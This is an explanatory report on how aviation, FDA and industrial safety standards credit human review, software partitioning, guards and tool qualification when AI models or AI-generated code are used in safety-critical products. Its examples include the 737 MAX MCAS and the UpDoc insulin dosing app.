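Aviation regulators are stricter about the warning that prompts the crew. The FAA treats the loss of a warning as a separate failure condition and classes it as major unless the maker can show otherwise. If a fault would be catastrophic without its warning, the chance of the fault and the loss of its warning occurring together must be as low as for any other catastrophic failure. The equipment that makes the human check possible must therefore be validated too.

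By this reasoning, if the quality officer relies on the batch-record assistant's links to find mistakes, the factory would need evidence that the links lead to the entries that matter, as well as a test that each link opens the right entry. The more harm a bad batch could do, the more evidence the factory would need. An assistant that omits the temperature excursion on page 212 would fail the FAA's first check, because nothing on the screen shows that anything is wrong.

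### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed within five months, one into the Java Sea in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On both flights, false readings from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. MCAS was automatic control rather than decision support, because it acted without input from the pilots, who were expected to notice and counteract a malfunction.

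According to the magazine FLYING, Boeing left MCAS out of pilots' training because it expected them to easily recognise a malfunction as runaway trim, a familiar fault in which the stabiliser keeps moving on its own. Boeing's hazard analysis classed unintended stabiliser movement caused by MCAS in normal flight as "major".

FAA allows a major failure to happen about 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. Because Boeing classed the malfunction as major, FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe also did not apply, so the design could depend on one sensor. If Boeing had assumed that crews might fail to recover, the same malfunction would have been classed as catastrophic and a single sensor would not have been acceptable.

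The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) and found that the accident pilots' responses did not match the hazard assessments' assumptions about recognition and response. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, pointed to a gap between those assumptions and the experience of crews who faced "multiple alarms and alerts at the same time". A pilot who might recognise runaway trim in isolation had to pick it out from several other warnings. The NTSB left analysis of the pilots' actions to the authorities in charge of the two investigations, so its report does not settle whether other crews would have recovered.

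The NTSB also criticised the FAA for guidance that allowed manufacturers to assume a pilot response but gave them no clear direction. The NTSB's seven recommendations included assessing the combined effect of all the alerts that a failure could set off.

The classification can also leave a bad assumption about the human response undetected. The FAA expects more extensive analysis for more severe failures, so when a maker assumes a good response, the failure gets a lower class and less of the analysis that might have exposed the assumption.

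The FAA revised its guidance in August 2024, partly because Congress had told it in 2020 to make makers clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times. The guidance now tells makers to consider the information the crew receives, the complexity of the action and the crew's training. It also warns that the number of failure conditions may affect how well the crew performs. These are improvements, but a maker can still assume that the crew will respond correctly without estimating how often it would fail to do so.

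Decision support is safer than MCAS in one important respect, because a wrong recommendation does nothing until somebody acts on it. A quality officer may also have hours to think, while the pilots had seconds. But a wrong recommendation to release a batch is harder to notice than an aircraft pitching down, which pilots can feel, because it looks the same as a right one.

### Model influence and decision consequence

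FDA proposed a more gradual way to give credit for other checks in a January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The guidance covers AI that produces information about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, including AI used in manufacturing. It excludes AI that makes a company more efficient, for example by drafting documents, without affecting patients or drug quality.

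A company first defines the question it wants to answer, then the model's exact role in answering it, and then the model risk. Model risk is the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision that causes harm. It combines two ratings:

- model influence: how much the model's output counts beside the other evidence;
- decision consequence: how serious the result of a wrong decision would be.

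FDA took these ideas from V&V 40, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for physics-based computer models of medical devices, such as a simulation of the stresses in an implant. An engineer with such a simulation usually also has bench tests, so it makes sense to ask how much of the decision depends on the simulation.

FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug in clinical trials can cause a life-threatening reaction, and participants have so far spent 24 hours in hospital after each dose. The company wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could then go home. The model risk is high because both the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are high. The decision would depend on the model's output alone, and a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment.

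In the second example, an AI vision system inspects the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume can lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release. FDA therefore rates the model's influence as low, which makes the model risk medium.

The rating determines how much evidence FDA expects. For a high-risk model, the agency may request full details of the data, training and testing, and will want stricter performance criteria. For some low-risk models, it may request very little.

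How much the sample reduces the model's influence depends on the fault. If the filling machine underfills every vial, a sample will reveal it almost at once. But if, to use invented figures, the machine underfills 10 vials in a batch of 10,000 and the AI misses all of them, a sample of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including at least one. The sample is good independent evidence about the batch as a whole, but a patient receives an individual vial, and the AI is nearly the only check on that vial.

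FDA's scheme has an advantage over the aviation method because the company must rate decision consequence without considering how it uses the model. Other evidence can therefore lower the influence rating but not the consequence rating. For example, the consequence of a bad vial is still rated as serious however many people check the vial. In aviation, an assumed crew response can lower the severity class, as it did for MCAS, and the class then no longer reflects the harm that would follow without that response.

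Under FDA's definition, a signature reduces a model's influence only if the signer also uses other evidence. The batch-record assistant therefore has low influence if the officer reads the full record first, and high influence if the officer works from the recommendation and its links. Releasing a bad batch could seriously harm patients in either case, so going by FDA's examples, relying on the links would raise the model risk from medium to high, even though the software and the signature are the same.

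The guidance is still a draft, as far as the public record shows. FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes it as one, as did Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 24 August 2026.

### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026, FDA's device centre put forward a similar two-part scheme for generative AI in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. FDA published the paper to collect comments on 26 questions, and it is neither draft nor final guidance. FDA states that the paper proposes no change of policy and does not address whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

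One axis of the scheme is how independently the software acts. *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on the FDA Law Blog (Lenz, 2026), lists four levels: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking with a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. The other axis is the consequence of relying on an incorrect output, from limited to severe.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, gives FDA's examples. A cardiovascular risk score is non-directive. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain carries much more, although both are only information. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

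FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. It would also consider how a conversation might realistically develop, since a chat that starts with general information can end with an instruction. Excessive caution would also count as an error, because sending every patient to the emergency department causes harm.

Lenz compares the scheme to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As software becomes more autonomous, people oversee it less and a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. On this reading, the independence axis represents the share of errors that people catch. FDA gives supervised software a lower risk rating than software acting alone because it expects the supervisor to catch some errors, but the rating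 does not account for how many. On the other axis, FDA may rate the consequences as worse when the user is a patient who cannot judge the output.

Covington points out that FDA has not said how much evidence it would expect in each region of the grid, or how the grid relates to the existing medical device classes. The grid also does not help a maker decide whether its software is a device, so the maker still has to apply the four criteria for decision support first.

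#### Testing the whole device

FDA is considering an approach to evidence modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. Nobody can test a generative model on every possible question, just as no examiner tests a doctor on every possible case, so the maker would first run the device through standard benchmarks. According to Innolitics, these cover ten elements in four groups: safety, clinical proficiency, performance across patients and conditions, and conduct when the software carries out tasks by itself. Unjustified confidence counts as a safety failure. The maker would test the final product, including its instructions and safeguards, because good results from the underlying language model alone would not be enough.

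The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic settings. FDA lists five approaches, in order of increasing rigour:

- running the device on past patients' data;
- running it silently beside normal care, with its output hidden from staff;
- having trained actors play patients;
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases;
- conducting a prospective study.

These approaches provide different parts of the evidence needed to give credit for human review. A silent trial can produce a good estimate of the advice error rate, *e*, but not of *d*, because doctors don't see the advice and so can't be misled by it. Clinicians who judge the output afterwards know they are looking for faults and may find more than a busy colleague would. A maker has to study doctors using the device to learn how they respond to its advice. FDA includes automation bias among the things to probe under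 communication, but has also indicated that not every device would need a prospective study.

#### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

FDA also raised the possibility of accepting "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring once a device is in use. The maker might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for gradual changes in performance.

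Innolitics strongly favours monitoring after launch. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before anyone uses the product, whereas monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted. The firm has a commercial interest, but its argument is sound for anything that changes after launch, because no earlier study can cover the new version when a supplier replaces its model a year later.

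Monitoring is less persuasive as a reason to require less evidence at the start, because the first patients are exposed to the device's errors while the data accumulate. Monitoring can also miss the same errors that doctors miss, since doctors will not report wrong advice they fail to notice. A device with a low *d* will therefore produce few complaints. Independent clinicians could find those errors by reviewing a sample, though rare errors would need large samples. Lenz adds that FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

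Comments closed on 19 October 2026. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported on 3 November that patients, providers and companies had submitted hundreds of comments, and that FDA planned to develop a policy. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper was meant to inform future guidance. That guidance could take a long time. Covington notes that FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance documents followed years later.

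### The error rate after review

All of these schemes give credit for a human response without quantifying it. Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the missing number.

As with the batch records, wrong advice gets past the reviewer in a share *e* × (1 − *d*) of all cases. But the reviewer can also do damage by replacing a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. The wrong-override rate, *r*, is the share of correct recommendations that meet this fate. Adding the two kinds of error gives the share of final decisions that are wrong:

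*e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *r*.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations and *e* is 2%, so 200 are wrong. If the reviewer never overrides good advice, *r* is zero and only the first term remains. If the reviewer catches 95% of the errors, 10 get through and the final error rate is 0.1%. If the reviewer catches 60%, 80 get through and the rate is 0.8%, eight times as high with the same software.

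| Detection rate (*d*) | Final error rate if *r* = 0 | Final error rate if *r* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.10% | 1.08% |
| 75% | 0.50% | 1.48% |
| 60% | 0.80% | 1.78% |

Suppose a regulator accepts at most 0.5% wrong decisions (an invented limit) and *r* is zero. The function passes if *d* is at least 75%. A maker that assumes *d* is 80% calculates 0.4% wrong decisions and meets the limit, while one that assumes 70% calculates 0.6% and exceeds it. Without any credit for review, the maker would have to cut the model's own error rate from 2% to 0.5%. Writing 80% instead of 70% in a risk assessment is much easier than removing three quarters of a model's errors, so a maker has a strong incentive to be optimistic about *d*.

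The right-hand column shows why *r* also matters. Most recommendations are correct, so even a small rate of wrong overrides produces many errors. Review helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, so *e* × *d* must exceed (1 − *e*) × *r*. With *e* at 2% and *d* at 60%, the break-even point is an *r* of about 1.2%. A reviewer who wrongly overrides a larger share of correct recommendations makes the results worse than if everyone had followed the software. If the model improves until *e* is 0.2%, the break-even point falls to about 0.12%.

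A single detection rate can also hide a failure to catch the most important errors. Suppose 19 out of 20 wrong recommendations contain an obvious slip, such as a dose in the wrong units, and the rest are plausible but dangerous misreadings of the patient's history. A reviewer who catches all of the slips but none of the misreadings has a *d* of 95%. A classification based on consequence would therefore need a separate *d* for each kind of harm.

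### Why detection may fall as errors become rare

The formula treats *e* and *d* as separate numbers, but there are good reasons to expect *d* to fall when *e* does. Carrying over the old detection rate after improving the model would therefore probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch. Experiments on reviewers are needed to measure how far *d* falls.

Reviewers get less practice at spotting wrong recommendations as the error rate, *e*, falls. A reviewer who handles 50 recommendations a day sees a wrong one about once a day if *e* is 2%, but only about once every 100 working days if *e* is 0.02%. In between, the reviewer sees thousands of correct recommendations and may forget what a wrong one looks like.

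When errors are rare, a reviewer's suspicions are also less likely to be justified. Suppose something looks odd to the reviewer in 90% of wrong recommendations and in 5% of correct ones. With *e* at 2%, about 27% of these suspicions are justified, so they are worth investigating. With *e* at 0.02%, only about 1 in 280 is justified. A sensible reviewer who has investigated 200 false alarms in a row will spend less time on the next, and telling them to stay vigilant doesn't change those odds.

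The remaining errors are probably harder to see, too. Developers tend to find and fix the obvious failures first, which leaves the plausible ones.

A maker that reuses the old value of *d*, the share of the model's errors that people catch, would not notice if it fell. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate *e* from 2% to 0.2%, and *d* falls from 95% to 50% as a result. The final error rate stays at 0.1%, but the maker would report 0.01%.

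The same problem affects tests of human review. To save time, a maker might give reviewers a set of cases in which half the recommendations are wrong. The reviewers would soon learn to distrust the software, and the test would probably yield a higher *d* than the same people achieve at work, where they may not see a wrong recommendation for months.

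## Separating validated from unvalidated parts inside the software

A maker can also justify less evidence for an AI model, without relying on a person to catch its mistakes, by designing the product so that a fault in the model cannot affect the parts that keep people safe. The maker can then concentrate the evidence on those parts and on the barrier that isolates them. Aviation engineers have long done this with ordinary software. The method is most reliable when the model and the protected parts exchange no data. In a decision-support product, the protected parts usually need data from the model, so the barrier has to let some through.

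### Partitions on a shared computer

An aircraft's autopilot and flight management system traditionally ran on separate computers that exchanged little beyond sensor and control data. Rushby (1999) explained in a NASA report, *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, that this arrangement kept a fault inside the computer where it arose. Newer designs run several functions on one computer. A fault in one function can then spread to the others through anything they share, such as memory, and partitioning tries to prevent this.

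Suppose an autopilot at level A, the strictest software level, shares a computer with a maintenance log at level C. Rushby's *Partitioning and Protection* describes barriers for memory, processing time and communication. Memory-protection hardware stops the log from overwriting the autopilot's data. A fixed timetable gives each program its own slots, so if the log gets stuck in an endless loop, it uses up only its own slots. On the network between the aircraft's computers, a separate device called a bus guardian stops a faulty computer from transmitting outside its slot.

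Under DO-178C, the log can stay at level C only if the applicant shows that the log cannot alter the autopilot's code, data, inputs or outputs, or take its processing time. Any software that enforces the partition must meet the highest level among the programs it separates, which here is level A, so engineers try to keep that software small. If the applicant cannot show that the partition holds, the log must also meet level A.

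Rushby's benchmark for a good partition is that it stops faults from spreading as effectively as separate processors with dedicated wiring would. He also gives an alternative from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, which requires software in one partition to behave and perform the same whatever runs in the others. This is easier to test because engineers can, for example, run an autopilot with dummy programs in the other partitions.

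Modern processors make the timing barrier harder to prove. Several cores run programs at the same time and share the same memory, so a busy program on one core can slow the autopilot on another without touching its data. FAA's *AC 20-193*, as quoted by Green Hills Software, requires each partition to stay within its time allowance whether the other cores are idle or busy. Using an operating system that follows ARINC 653, the industry specification for partitioned avionics, does not guarantee robust partitioning, according to the specification itself, as quoted by Rapita Systems.

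IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, has a similar rule. It has three safety classes, A to C. Class C is the strictest and covers software that could contribute to death or serious injury (aviation's lettering runs the other way). A part of the software inherits the class of the whole unless the device maker documents why it belongs in a lower class and how the design segregates it from the rest. The simplest way to segregate parts is to run them on different processors with no shared resources.

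All of these barriers stop *unintended* interactions. Rushby's slides include two definitions from a paper by certification authorities that show why this limit matters. Component X is strictly protected from component Y if nothing Y does can affect how X operates. It is safely protected if nothing Y does can affect X's safety properties. An autopilot can be strictly protected from a maintenance log because it never needs the log. A dose calculator that gets its readings from a language model cannot be strictly protected from the model, because a wrong reading reaches it through an intended connection. Its maker can aim only for safe protection, which depends on what the calculator does with a wrong reading.

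### Products with several functions

The *21st Century Cures Act* lets device makers separate whole functions in a similar way, because FDA may assess an excluded function only for its effect on a regulated function in the same product.

If an app calculated insulin doses and also kept a food diary, FDA would review the calculator but not how well the diary works. It could still ask whether the diary might slow the calculator down, alter its stored readings or cover its output on the screen. If the diary also estimated carbohydrates and the calculator used those estimates, a wrong estimate could produce a wrong dose, and the maker would have to address that risk in its submission for the calculator. The policy therefore gives makers a reason to keep connections between functions few and simple.

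### Guards around a model

When the trusted part needs the model's output, a maker can put a guard between them, which is a checker that limits what the output can do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recommend treating AI components as untrusted black boxes and checking them from outside while they run. Their earlier paper, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), gives the reason: engineers need a near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which the paper considers infeasible for machine learning. A guard, however, can be simple enough for engineers to understand completely.

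For the batch-record assistant, the guard could be a short program that compares every recorded temperature, weight and test result with its permitted range. It needs the model's recommendation and the readings, which it must take from the data feed, not from the model's summary. If the model recommends release and any reading is out of range, the guard withholds the recommendation and shows the officer the reading. This would catch the temperature excursion on page 212, which an officer who only followed the model's links would miss.

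A guard can detect 100% of the errors its rules describe, but it detects no others. Its detection rate doesn't fall when errors become rare, as a person's may. If an operator's handwritten note explains that a temperature probe had come loose, the logged readings may all be in range but meaningless, and the guard cannot interpret the note. A sensor stuck at 20 degrees would give the guard and the model the same false reading. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the safety argument has to address the reliance of a guard and an AI component on similar input data.

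A guard's rules can also be incomplete, so it can pass verification and still fail validation. In Tan's case study, an AI system wrote a program to generate the geometry of part of an aircraft wing, and the geometry met all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Later in the same workflow, the calculated stresses looked favourable, but the evidence that the calculation was precise enough fell short of what the plan required. The workflow therefore referred the result to an engineer instead of passing it. A guard that could only pass or block the result would have had no suitable option.

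When outputs are too varied for simple rules, a second AI model could serve as the guard. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* avoids using AI for the guard in its example, because AI could make the guard's behaviour impossible to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that an AI guard may be unavoidable for tasks such as perception, but want it to differ in design from the system it monitors and to be demonstrably more reliable. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, a telecoms engineer similarly said that separate AI systems should generate code and its guardrails, much as a developer should not be the only tester of their own code.

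The two models may make the same mistakes even if the maker buys them from different companies. Tan cites a 2025 comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, who found that the models' errors were substantially correlated. Among the larger and more accurate models, errors were highly correlated even across providers. To use invented figures, suppose the first model gets 2% of its outputs wrong. If the checker misses 10% of those errors, 0.2% of all outputs are undetected errors. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes and the checker misses 60%, the figure is 1.2%. The maker therefore has to test the checker on the first model's actual mistakes.

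A guard can also check whether the model's *input* resembles the conditions for which the maker has evidence. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to derive those conditions from past data, so that a monitor can flag anything outside them. The method describes each situation by continuous measurements, so it suits an aircraft's speed and altitude much better than a patient's account of how they feel.

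### One message through the UpDoc device

UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281) after its maker showed that it was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, a device already on the market. d-Nav also calculates insulin doses, but patients type in their readings or transfer them from a meter. UpDoc added conversation by voice and chat.

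Neither FDA's summary nor the company's mentions a language model. UpDoc (2026) announced in June that it had the first cleared software device to use large language models with patients. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), Innolitics was initially unsure whether the announcement referred to the December clearance or a newer one, but by August it was treating K253281 as the device with the language model. The law firm Steptoe reads the record the same way in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, with the language model handling the conversation and a fixed algorithm handling the dosing.

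According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the product's cloud software consists of a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service. The patient's doctor, or another trained provider, first enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them, the glucose target and the response to symptoms in a web portal. The software computes every dose from these settings. The provider therefore approves a procedure in advance and does not review each recommendation, so the safety case does not depend on the provider catching each error.

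Suppose a patient who takes 20 units every night says, "I was 118 this morning, I took my 20 units, and I felt shaky before breakfast." The Conversation Service has to turn this into a fasting glucose reading, a record that the patient took the dose, and a symptom. Innolitics infers, partly from the company's patents, that the language model fills in fixed fields, which the software confirms and checks before passing them on. The Clinical Service applies the provider's plan. If the plan treats shakiness as a sign of low blood sugar and cuts the dose by 20%, the software tells the patient to take 16 units. The provider can see the reading, the symptom and the new dose in the portal.

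The company's summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, describes several limits on the calculation. A dose can change by at most 20% at a time unless the provider sets another limit. The provider allows increases only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. Decreases can happen daily, but repeated decreases trigger a provider review. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

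The table shows how some possible mistakes would affect the same message. It assumes that the plan acts on a single reading, that the target range is 80 to 130, and that the software rejects impossible values.

| What the Conversation Service records | What the Clinical Service does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 118 and shakiness (correct) | Applies the plan's response to shakiness | 16 units |
| 11,800 | Rejects the value | The app asks again |
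| 118 and a symptom that is not in the plan | Locks | No new dose, and possibly a needless trip to the doctor |
| 180 and no symptom | Treats the reading as high | Up to 24 units |

In the last row, the patient may take 50% more insulin than the plan intended when their blood sugar may already be too low, even though the Clinical Service has worked correctly and stayed within its limits. Averaging several readings would help, but not always enough. For example, readings of 115, 120 and a false 180 average 138, still above the target. The lock doesn't help, because it responds only to symptoms that the Conversation Service has recorded. It might even discourage patients from mentioning symptoms, if a minor one such as a sore knee is enough to stop their dosing instructions.

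The software then has to show the calculated dose to the patient. If the language model writes the reply, it could change a number that the Clinical Service calculated correctly. A maker can avoid this by displaying the Clinical Service's number directly.

Innolitics concludes that such a design shifts the main risk from the model inventing a dose to the model extracting the wrong facts. There is little public evidence on that point. FDA accepted software, cybersecurity and usability testing, and the manufacturer did no clinical testing for the submission. FDA treated the Conversation Service as part of the device and reviewed software documentation of the kind it expects for products with a "major level of concern". But its summary does not report how often the service records a wrong value or misses a symptom, so outsiders cannot estimate how often patients fall into the last row of the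 table.

### Changing one part without retesting the rest

*Partitioning* (Charrier, 2015) gives two reasons for separating software on aircraft: to mix programs of different levels and to limit the impact of an update. If engineers change the maintenance log, they retest it and confirm that it stays within its memory and time slots, but their evidence for the autopilot remains valid. Similarly, UpDoc could redesign a chart without revalidating the dosing arithmetic, as long as the Clinical Service still receives the same data in the same units.

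The FDA lets device makers agree some changes with it in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Changes consistent with the plan don't need a new submission. UpDoc's plan covers default values and definitions, new insulin products, extra dosing features, the user interface, and new ways of entering data. After any change, the software must pass every automated test, including older tests that check whether the change broke something else. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. The company must also preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", which means the same inputs must always produce the same dose.

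It is reasonable to require an exact match from a glucose meter that sends a number, but no finite test can establish one for a language model that interprets speech. Tan gives a rule of thumb that if *n* independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A perfect score on 300 test conversations is therefore compatible with an error rate of 1%, and a perfect score on 3,000 with 0.1%. If 10,000 patients each reported one reading a day, an error rate of 0.1% would mean 10 wrong readings a day. The rule also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that nobody changes the model afterwards.

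### Changes that escape the plan

When a supplier updates a hosted model without notice, the device maker's own code still matches the version it tested, but the conversational part may behave differently. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI raises this problem in Question 24. The paper suggests that makers could repeat their original benchmarks after a model changes, possibly under a change control plan, but they can do this only if they know about the change.

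Innolitics advises makers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of updates. FDA has also suggested a voluntary file in which model developers could commit to giving such notice. In case these protections fail, Innolitics has proposed rerunning a set of tests every night. This should reveal a large drop in performance within a day, though some patients will already have used the new version. Small changes are harder to detect. In 500 conversations, a rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 1% would add only two or three errors, which could easily be chance. Where people review the model's output, the maker may also have to check that the reviewers can still catch its mistakes.

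Even if the supplier freezes the model, its behaviour can change with its prompt (the maker's standing instructions) or with the documents that the software retrieves for it. Suppose the factory's document team replaces a procedure for temperature excursions. The next morning, the batch-record assistant retrieves the new text and begins to recommend releasing batches that it would have rejected the day before. The software's change log is empty because no programmer changed anything. Innolitics recommends controlling prompts, models, tools and thresholds as software. By the same reasoning, the factory should record which version of each document the assistant retrieved, or it will not be able to reconstruct why the recommendation changed.

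A change control plan can also allow changes with wider effects than its categories suggest. UpDoc's plan lets the company change how the system defines symptoms, such as those of low blood sugar. The company's summary describes changes in this category as not altering "clinical decision logic". But if a new definition no longer includes shakiness, the same patient message can produce a different dose even though the arithmetic is unchanged. The plan also treats support for another language, such as Spanish or Mandarin, as an improvement to the interface. That is fair for printed instructions, but if patients also begin to speak to the model in Mandarin, the company needs new evidence that the model extracts readings and symptoms correctly from Mandarin speech.

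None of the plan's categories mentions replacing the language model. According to the company's summary, UpDoc would evaluate any change outside the plan and decide whether it needs a new submission. The company would therefore be the first to judge changes to the component whose behaviour is hardest to predict. Adding model replacement to the plan would not solve this by itself, because such plans work by specifying acceptable results in advance. That is practical for a dosing table with a few hundred entries, but for open-ended conversation the maker can specify only a sample of tests and a tolerable error rate, and FDA would have to decide whether both are good enough.

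### Two outputs on one screen

Even when the software separates them perfectly, an unvalidated part can undermine a validated one if the user sees both outputs on the same screen. Suppose the batch-record assistant runs on one computer and the guard on another, and neither can alter the other's data. The guard correctly lists a temperature excursion, but the model's summary beside it wrongly attributes the excursion to a known sensor fault. An officer who reads the summary first may dismiss the guard's warning, even though no software fault has crossed the partition.

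A maker could look for this by adapting Rockwell Collins's test for partitions, in which engineers run one program with dummies in the other partitions and check that its behaviour doesn't depend on what those partitions contain. The factory could give some officers only the guard's list and others the same list with the model's summary, then compare their decisions. If officers who see the summary dismiss more genuine excursions, the model affects the safety function however well the code is separated, and the factory should validate the two together.

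## AI tools used to build and analyse safety-critical software

Engineers can also use AI to write software that contains no AI. An AI assistant drafts the code, an engineer reviews it, and only the code goes into the aircraft or car. A partition in the finished product cannot isolate the assistant's mistakes, because they are already in the code that the partition protects. Safety standards address this problem through tool qualification, a process developed for compilers, code generators and automated checkers long before language models were available.

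### When an aviation tool needs qualification

DO-178C requires developers of airborne software to carry out processes such as reviewing code and testing it against its requirements. A tool needs qualification only if it eliminates, reduces or automates one of these processes and nobody verifies its output. A code generator therefore needs no qualification if the developer reviews and tests its output like any other code.

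Tool qualification aims to provide confidence "at least equivalent to that of the processes" that the tool replaces, according to DO-178C as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that the drafting committee wanted to encourage automated tools because they can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis.

DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria, and DO-330 sets out the evidence for five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. A tool's qualification level depends on its criterion and on the level of the software it helps to produce, which ranges from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D. The levels below come from the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which accepts DO-330 as a method of qualification.

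| Criterion | What the tool could do | Example | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put an error into the airborne software | Code generator | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Miss an error, when the developer also uses its result to drop or reduce other checks | Tool that tests a design model, so that the developer can verify less of the code generated from it | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
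| 3 | Miss an error | Checker for coding rules | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Pothon explains criterion 2 by comparing the checks in DO-178C to filters, each of which may catch errors that another misses. If a developer uses a tool's result to justify dropping a check, an error has fewer chances of being caught, so the developer needs stronger evidence that the tool works. At TQL-4, the tool's documentation must describe everything the tool does, and someone must verify that the tool matches that description. If the supplier cannot provide this, the developer may qualify the tool at TQL-5 instead, but must then keep the check it would otherwise have dropped. According to Rapita Systems, testing a tool at TQL-1 is almost as rigorous as testing level A flight software.

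DO-330 requires validation of the tool as well as verification. The user must check that the tool's requirements are complete and relevant to the credit claimed, then run the tool in its operating environment. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) notes that qualification is tied to a specific application and that the user is fully responsible for it, even if the supplier provides the documents. A supplier therefore could not sell a language model as "qualified" independently of a specific application.

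A language model would be hard to qualify at the stricter levels because nobody can list everything it does. It is more practical to qualify a checker and leave the generator unqualified. *Streamlined Airborne Software Development for Large UAVs* (2025) describes a conventional program that generates communications code for large drones. Its developers found manual verification of the code laborious and error-prone, so they are working on automated checks and hope to qualify the toolchain at TQL-5 for software up to level C. A generator whose output nobody verified would need TQL-3 at level C, so the plan presumably depends on the checks. In a NASA report, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues investigated a similar idea for model checkers, which are complex programs that search a design for violations of a stated property. The model checker writes out its proof, a separate program checks it, and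 the developer qualifies only the program that checks the proof.

### One braking function under three standards

Suppose an AI assistant writes the function that decides when to apply a vehicle's brakes, and an engineer reviews the code. Under aviation rules, the assistant would meet criterion 1 because it could introduce an error into the software, but it would not need to be qualified if the developer carried out all the usual verification.

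IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, defines three classes of development tool. Ibrahim and Durak describe T1 tools, such as text editors, as those that generate no output in the executable code. A T2 tool, such as a program that runs tests, can fail to reveal an error but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces something that contributes to the executable code, so the braking assistant is T3.

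Under ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, the maker assesses for each use of a tool whether a malfunction could introduce a safety-related error or fail to detect one. If it could, the maker rates its confidence that something will prevent or detect the malfunction. High confidence gives tool confidence level TCL1, medium gives TCL2 and anything lower gives TCL3. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For tools that do need it, one accepted method is validation with tests. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) reports using this method on an existing verification tool, treating it as a black box and testing it on a subset of possible cases.

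| Standard | Class of the braking assistant | What the engineer's review can change |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 | Criterion 1, so TQL-1 for level A software | No qualification if the developer fully verifies the code |
| IEC 61508 | T3 | Still T3, but review and testing can help control the tool's faults if evidence that it meets its specification is unavailable |
| ISO 26262 | Possible safety impact | TCL1 and no qualification, if the maker has high confidence that review and testing will detect errors |

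Under all three standards, human review can replace evidence about the tool, so the maker may never have to measure how often the assistant writes bad code. A good argument for this is that the standards don't require such measurements for human programmers either. Because programmers make mistakes, the standards require checks that should find them, whoever wrote the code.

The strength of the argument depends on the checks. ISO 26262 leaves the most room for optimism, because the maker's own rating of detection can move the same assistant from TCL3 to TCL1. That rating is a non-numerical judgement of the detection rate, *d*. DO-178C leaves less room for a generous estimate, because it specifies the verification that the developer must carry out.

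### What the review must consist of

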